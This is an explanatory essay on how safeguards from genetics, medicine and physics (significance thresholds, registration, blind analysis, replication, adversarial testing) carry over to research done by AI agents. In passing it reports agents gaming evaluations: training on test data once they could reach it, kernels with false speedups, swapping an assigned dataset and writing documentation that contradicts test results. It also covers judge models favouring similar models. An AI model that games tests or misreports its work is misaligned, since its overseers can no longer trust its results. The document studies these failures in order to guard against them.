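At the genome-wide significance threshold, the chance of even one false positive in the whole study is about 5%. The genome has more than a million common variants, but people inherit neighbouring variants together, so many of the tests repeat each other. *Revisiting the genome-wide significance threshold for common variant GWAS* (Chen, Boehnke and colleagues, 2021) says that the threshold was proposed in response to the many false positives from candidate-gene studies, and that several groups later arrived at nearly the same number independently.

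Ioannidis's calculation shows how much the strict threshold raises the share of findings that are true. Suppose that 100 of a million variants affect a disease. A study with a 5% threshold and 80% power finds 80 of them along with 50,000 false positives, so 0.2% of its findings are true. If the strict threshold reduces power to 20%, the study finds only 20 of them but an average of 0.05 false positives, so 99.8% of its findings are true.

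Larger samples can restore the lost power, and they don't have to be a million times larger. The sample a study needs is proportional to (z + 0.84)², where z is the number of standard errors that a result must exceed and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. The 5% threshold requires 1.96 standard errors and the strict one 5.45, so the sample must grow by a factor of

(5.45 + 0.84)² / (1.96 + 0.84)² = 5.05.

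Geneticists also began to demand replication. *Is Replication the Gold Standard for Validating Genome-Wide Association Findings?* describes replication in a second sample as a common criterion for reviewers. It also predicts that even well-designed genome-wide studies will be very difficult to replicate, which turned out to be too pessimistic. O'Sullivan and Ioannidis (2021), in *Reproducibility in the UK biobank of genome-wide significant signals*, checked 6,289 variants from earlier studies against new data, and 85% passed the strict significance threshold again.

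The replication rate was 94.8% for genetic variants linked to measured traits such as blood pressure and 58.1% for those linked to diagnoses. Nearly all the failures among diagnoses came from asthma and eczema, which doctors define less consistently than blood pressure. Some of the links that failed to replicate may still be real, because the second sample may have been too small to detect them.

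Depression research has recovered too. *Trans-ancestry genome-wide study of depression identifies 697 associations* (2025) compared 688,808 people with depression with over four million without it. Scores based on its results explain at most 5.8% of the variation in people's liability to depression, so the candidate-gene researchers had been looking for large effects where there were only tiny ones. But the recovery was uneven. According to CU Boulder, geneticists had known for years that the candidate-gene approach was flawed, while researchers in other fields, including psychology, kept publishing such studies.

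An agent's operator can correct for many tests in the same way if someone counts the tests. Karpathy's agent tried around 700 changes to a training recipe. If none had worked, about 35 would still have passed a 5% threshold by chance. Dividing 0.05 by 700 lowers the threshold to about 0.00007, and by the formula above, each change then needs about three times as many training runs.

This safeguard has partly carried over. Sun and colleagues' selection method makes such a correction, but many research agents keep whatever scores best. Geneticists also have the advantage that the genome limits how many variants they can test. An agent can keep inventing hypotheses, and only a complete log shows how many it tried.

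### Registration

A clinical trial usually measures several outcomes, such as blood pressure, heart attacks and deaths. Researchers who choose the main outcome after seeing the results can pick whichever one makes the treatment look best. Trial registration is meant to prevent this by having researchers enter the main outcome in a public registry in advance, so that readers can compare the entry with the published paper.

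*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, 2 (8%) did. All of the later trials but none of the earlier ones had been registered before publication.

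This evidence is only correlational, because the date and the registration coincide completely. Anything else that changed around 2000, such as a shortage of effective new drugs, could explain the drop. Kaplan and Irvin did rule out a change in the use of placebos, since the later trials compared their drug with a placebo about as often as the earlier ones. But the start dates they list raise another doubt, because 18 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before the registry opened in 2000 and so can't have registered before they began.

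The other outcomes in the later trials are better evidence. Twelve of the 25 trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main one. If the researchers had been free to choose which measure to treat as the main one, about half of these trials could have reported a success, close to the 57% that did in the earlier period.

Registration hasn't made the same difference everywhere. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of new cancer drugs favoured the drug as often as unregistered ones did. This comparison is also correlational, and researchers may have registered their most promising trials first.

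*Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen et al., 2023) matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 others on similar topics. The preregistered studies had larger samples but did not report fewer positive results or smaller effects. One reason may be that hardly anyone compares the plan with the paper. In an analysis of 201 articles cited in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* (Hullman, 2026), only 5% of reviewers mentioned looking at the preregistration.

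The best-known claim that such safeguards work came from a 2023 paper by Protzko and colleagues. According to *Scientific rigor proponents retract paper on benefits of scientific rigor*, it reported that preregistration, large samples and open methods had raised the replicability of 16 findings to 86%. The journal retracted it in September 2024. According to the retraction notice, quoted in *An own-goal in replication science* (2024), the team had not preregistered the analyses behind the main claim, despite stating in the paper that it had. The team had also chosen outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data. Jessica Hullman's blog post *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024) adds that the journal investigated for more than seven months after two critics raised the problem.

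The retraction removes the most direct evidence that the safeguards work together, though it doesn't show that they fail. It also shows that a paper can be labelled preregistered when its main analysis was not, so the label needs to be checked against the plan.

The date on which a plan was registered is much less informative for an agent's experiment than for a drug trial. A drug trial takes years, so a plan registered at the start must have come before the results. An agent that runs an experiment in five minutes could try ten versions in under an hour, then register the one that worked and run it again. A registered plan is therefore of little use without a log of the agent's earlier runs.

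Chen and colleagues' study of ten alignment failures nearly combined the two, because the agents described each method before seeing its result and the team recorded every attempt. But the descriptions did not commit the agents to a hypothesis or to an analysis that could refute it.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes preregistration for alignment research in general and tamper-evident logs for the highest-stakes claims. In a common design, each log entry contains a short code calculated from the previous entry, so a program can detect whether anyone has changed or deleted an old one. The log can't reveal experiments that someone ran on another machine. Preregistration in its usual form has not carried over to AI research, where few researchers publish a plan before an experiment, but complete logs could serve much of the same purpose.

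### Registered reports

A registered report goes further than preregistration, because reviewers judge the question and the methods before anyone has results. If they approve, the journal commits to publishing the paper even if the result is negative, so researchers don't need to search for a positive result to get published.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Scheel and colleagues consider less publication bias and fewer false positives a plausible explanation, but the comparison is correlational. Researchers chose which format to use, and those who expect a negative result have a good reason to choose a registered report. Researchers also use registered reports to repeat findings they doubt.

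Two earlier comparisons that van den Akker and colleagues describe found a lower share of positive results in preregistered studies than in other studies (64% against 79%, and 48% against 66%). Both comparisons included registered reports, whose plans are peer reviewed before the study is done. Van den Akker and colleagues excluded registered reports and found no difference, which suggests that advance review matters more than preregistration alone.

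Registered reports don't seem to make research less original. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports much higher for rigour and about the same for novelty and creativity.

Machine learning researchers tried registered reports at workshops attached to NeurIPS in 2020 and 2021. Authors submitted proposals without results, and those whose proposals passed review then ran the experiments. The main conferences have not adopted registered reports as their usual procedure.

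They would suit some automated research well. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, for example, a reviewer who read the plan for the accuracy alarm could have objected that the tests were too small while the agent still had time to enlarge them. The format is much less suited to an agent that tunes a training recipe, because each experiment depends on the result of the previous one. For such work, a held-out test that the agent can't see is a better safeguard.

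### Blind analysis

Physicists sometimes hide a result from themselves while they analyze it, because people tend to look for mistakes when a result is surprising and stop looking when it matches their expectations. In a blind analysis, a computer adds a secret number to the result. If the result is 10.0 and the secret number is 3.7, the team sees 13.7 and can't tell whether the result agrees with the theory. The team must finish correcting errors before anyone reveals the secret number.

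The Muon g-2 experiment at Fermilab in the United States measured the magnetism of the muon, a heavy relative of the electron. Two people outside the team set a clock in the experiment to a frequency that they kept secret. The team needed this frequency to calculate the final value, and learned it in 2021 only after completing its analysis.

Medicine has better evidence for blinding than physics, where the argument rests mostly on experience. In *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (2012), Hróbjartsson and colleagues collected trials in which one assessor knew which treatment a patient had received and another did not. The assessors who knew exaggerated the benefit, expressed as an odds ratio, by 36% on average. Both kinds of assessor worked in the same trials, so this is much stronger evidence than a comparison between different studies.

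AI research has adopted one form of blinding, the held-out test, and experts sometimes grade papers without knowing whether a person or an AI wrote them. It rarely disguises results from the analyst, as physicists do. Doing so could help with poorly tuned baselines. Suppose an agent compares a new optimizer with AdamW. If the operator labels the two sets of results A and B and withholds the key, the agent has no reason to check A's failed runs more carefully than B's.

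Operators can blind an agent more thoroughly than a person because they control what it reads, but they must also control which files it can open. An agent with access to the labels could look them up. Similarly, in one of Bertran and colleagues' experiments, agents trained on the test data once they could reach it. Blinding has therefore partly carried over, and better for scores than for the rest of the analysis.

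### Release of code and data

Other researchers can rerun an analysis only if they have its code and data. Machine learning has done more than most sciences to make these available. In 2019, NeurIPS introduced a checklist for authors to report details such as their settings and the number of runs, along with a policy encouraging them to submit code. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau et al., 2021) reports that the share of accepted papers with code rose from about half in 2018 to about three quarters in 2019. Sharing code was already becoming more common, so the policy may not explain all of the increase. Organisers also set up reproducibility challenges, in which volunteers, many of them students, try to reproduce published papers.

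The benefit of publishing code is clearest when others can easily run it to test a claim. Users exposed the false speedups of Sakana's kernels within about a day because the company had published the kernels. For automated research, the logs matter as well, since Luo and colleagues found that an AI auditor could hardly detect faults from the paper alone. They recommend that journals and conferences require authors to submit logs and code.

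Rerunning published code shows that the reported number came from the reported procedure, but not that the result is right. Anyone who reruns a script with a bug will get the same wrong number, and a benchmark that leaked into the training data will produce the same inflated score.

The practice of releasing data and code has carried over to academic AI research but much less to the companies with the strongest models, which keep most of their training data, code and internal experiments private. Navaie suggests a compromise: when a company can't publish a result in full, it would list what it withholds, give its reasons, explain how an outside checker could get access and state when it will reconsider. Without such a list, outsiders can't tell whether the missing evidence would have changed the conclusion.

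### Replication by copies of one model

Genetics shows that independent replication can be effective when new data are available, but psychology shows that it also requires large samples. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* reports that its replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect an effect as large as the original, so a replication that found nothing was unlikely to have missed an effect of that size by chance.

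Independent replication seems to be rare in alignment research. Navaie checked ten papers for any mention of an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break the main claim, and found none. He coded the papers alone, and the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval reaches 27.8%. A quarter of alignment papers could therefore still mention such a check.

Agents could make replication much cheaper, but several copies of one model are not several independent researchers. Suppose that a reviewer catches 70% of the errors in a paper. Two reviewers whose mistakes are unrelated both miss an error with a probability of

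0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09,

so 9% of the errors remain. If the two reviewers always miss the same errors, 30% remain, and the second reviewer has added nothing. For cases in between, let ρ be the correlation between the reviewers' misses. The share that remains is

0.09 + 0.21ρ.

| Correlation between misses | Errors that remain after two reviews |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 0.25 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 0.75 | 25% |
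| 1 | 30% |

Copies of a model don't behave identically, because their choice of words is partly random. Running a model again can catch a careless slip, but not an error the model can't recognise. Suppose a quarter of all errors are of this second kind, and the model catches 93% of the others in each review. One review leaves about 30% of the errors, two leave about 25.4%, and a hundred still leave 25%.

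Different models also make similar mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If the questions have four options, two wrong answers picked at random would match a third of the time. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between large, accurate models from different companies.

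The 60% matters for replication because two agents that reach the same wrong answer appear to confirm each other, whereas two different wrong answers would alert a reader to a problem. It is not a value of ρ, because it doesn't measure how often both models are wrong.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel and colleagues, found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that models used as judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. The models tested are now old, so the exact figures may have changed. If the trend has continued, using a second company's model as a reviewer helps less than it used to.

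A replication is more independent if the second team also writes its own code and measures the result differently. Replication has partly carried over, since reruns are common and easy but independent checks of important claims are neither.

### Adversarial testing

In adversarial testing, somebody tries to prove a claim wrong. For example, companies hire security experts to break into their networks, because the experts find weaknesses that routine tests miss. AI developers already use this method, which they call red-teaming, on their models, but they use it less on their research results.

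Fa and Culjak (2026) argue in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* that a result agents find in existing data is incomplete, and should not be accepted, until it includes the best attempt to refute it. Their reasoning is that agents have made it very easy to produce an analysis that supports a claim, and just as easy to look for ways the claim fails.

An example using American survey data on vitamin D and depression illustrates the danger. One agent had to find that people with more vitamin D were less depressed, and another had to find no relation. Both had to use defensible methods, and both succeeded. The first reported that a rise of 10 units of vitamin D was associated with a fall of 0.045 points in the depression score (95% confidence interval 0.023 to 0.068). The second reported no association, with a p-value of 0.855.

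The two results conflict less than Fa and Culjak suggest. The second agent gave its result per unit of vitamin D. Multiplied by ten, its interval runs from a fall of 0.050 points to a rise of 0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent's analysis was mainly less precise, and the agent described the result as no association. Both agents still reached the conclusions they were instructed to reach, and a reader who saw only one report would have had no warning of this.

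Fa and Culjak point to POPPER, a system from 2025, as evidence that agents can do the opposite. It takes a hypothesis, works out what else would have to be true if the hypothesis held, and tests these predictions one after another. A long series of tests would normally produce false positives, so POPPER converts each p-value into an e-value, a number that averages at most 1 if there is no effect. One standard conversion is

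e = 1 / (2√p).

The system multiplies the e-values and accepts the hypothesis once the product reaches 20. If there is no effect, the chance that the product ever gets that high is at most 1 in 20, however many tests the agent runs. Suppose three tests give p-values of 0.01, 0.6 and 0.005. The e-values are 5, 0.65 and 7.1, and their product is about 23, so the system accepts the hypothesis. The second test lowers the product and can't be left out.

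According to Fa and Culjak, POPPER validated hypotheses about as well as bioinformaticians with doctorates, in a fraction of the time. But its guarantee covers only errors due to chance, so a low p-value is misleading if the agent chooses a prediction that would hold even if the hypothesis were false. POPPER also works only with existing databases, and Fa and Culjak think that claims in biology also need new experiments. AI research has an advantage here, because an agent can train a new model to test a prediction, whereas it can't recruit new patients to test a biological one.

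Navaie would require at least one independent and hostile replication of every major safety claim, with the critique published alongside the paper. He argues that alignment researchers need stricter standards than other AI researchers because they have to show that a model will not do something, even under pressure. Nine of the ten papers in his sample discussed their limitations, but only four reported worst-case or adversarial results. Those four were the papers on red-teaming and robustness, where such tests are the subject of the research.

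Nobody has yet shown that Navaie's rules improve research. He tested whether people could apply them consistently to eight papers, and agreement was good (0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). This shows only that the rules are clear enough to score. An agent that must find faults may also invent some, as the false alarms from Luo and colleagues' auditor suggest. Adversarial testing has carried over well for models but only partly for claims about them. The best evidence for adversarial testing comes from audits of models with a planted secret.

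### Using safeguards to score papers

Because conferences receive more papers than people can review, several groups want AI reviewers to check for these safeguards. Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, examined 23 recent papers that link signals a machine can detect to the quality of research. She objects to using replication, preregistration or robustness as a general measure of a paper's quality.

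Her main argument is that each signal can be wrong in both directions. A false effect replicates reliably if every repeat has the same flaw, such as a poorly tuned baseline. A real improvement can fail to replicate if the benchmark is too small to detect it, or if the effect exists only under narrower conditions than the original paper claimed. Preregistration works well for confirming a hypothesis, but much progress in machine learning comes from exploring data and building better tests. A conference that required preregistration would discourage such work.

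In a multiverse analysis, a researcher tests how robust a result is by repeating the analysis under every reasonable combination of choices and reporting how often the result holds. If it holds in 80% of 500 versions, that doesn't mean the claim has an 80% chance of being true, because somebody chose which versions to include and they are not a random sample. Even ten thousand versions could all rely on the same bad measurement.

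How useful a piece of information is also depends on the decision it informs. Hullman used a statistical model fitted to psychology studies to calculate how much a reader gains from knowing whether a result replicated. Knowing this helped to identify results with a strong signal relative to the noise, but it had no value for deciding whether the effect had the right direction, because it would never have changed the reader's decision.

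She expects authors to adapt as well. If a reviewer rewards a signal, authors will work on producing it and neglect improvements it doesn't measure, such as a better theory. Letting a person make the final decision doesn't solve this, because busy reviewers tend to rely on the flags they see.

Genetics is a partial counterexample, since a strict threshold and required replication did separate true findings from false ones. But geneticists applied these safeguards to one narrow kind of claim, that a variant is associated with a trait, and they could measure the variant very accurately. Few claims in alignment research are so well defined.

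Hullman accepts automated checks as what she calls integrity filters, which look for specific faults such as invented citations, plagiarism, missing materials or numbers that the code doesn't reproduce. A paper that fails such a filter has a definite problem, though passing is little evidence of the paper's value.

A program could catch several of the faults in automated research, such as an agent replacing the dataset it was told to use or writing documentation that contradicts the results of its own tests. The main fault of the paper on the accuracy alarm was that its evidence was too weak for its conclusion. No such filter would have rejected the paper for that, since its numbers were not made up and its code ran.
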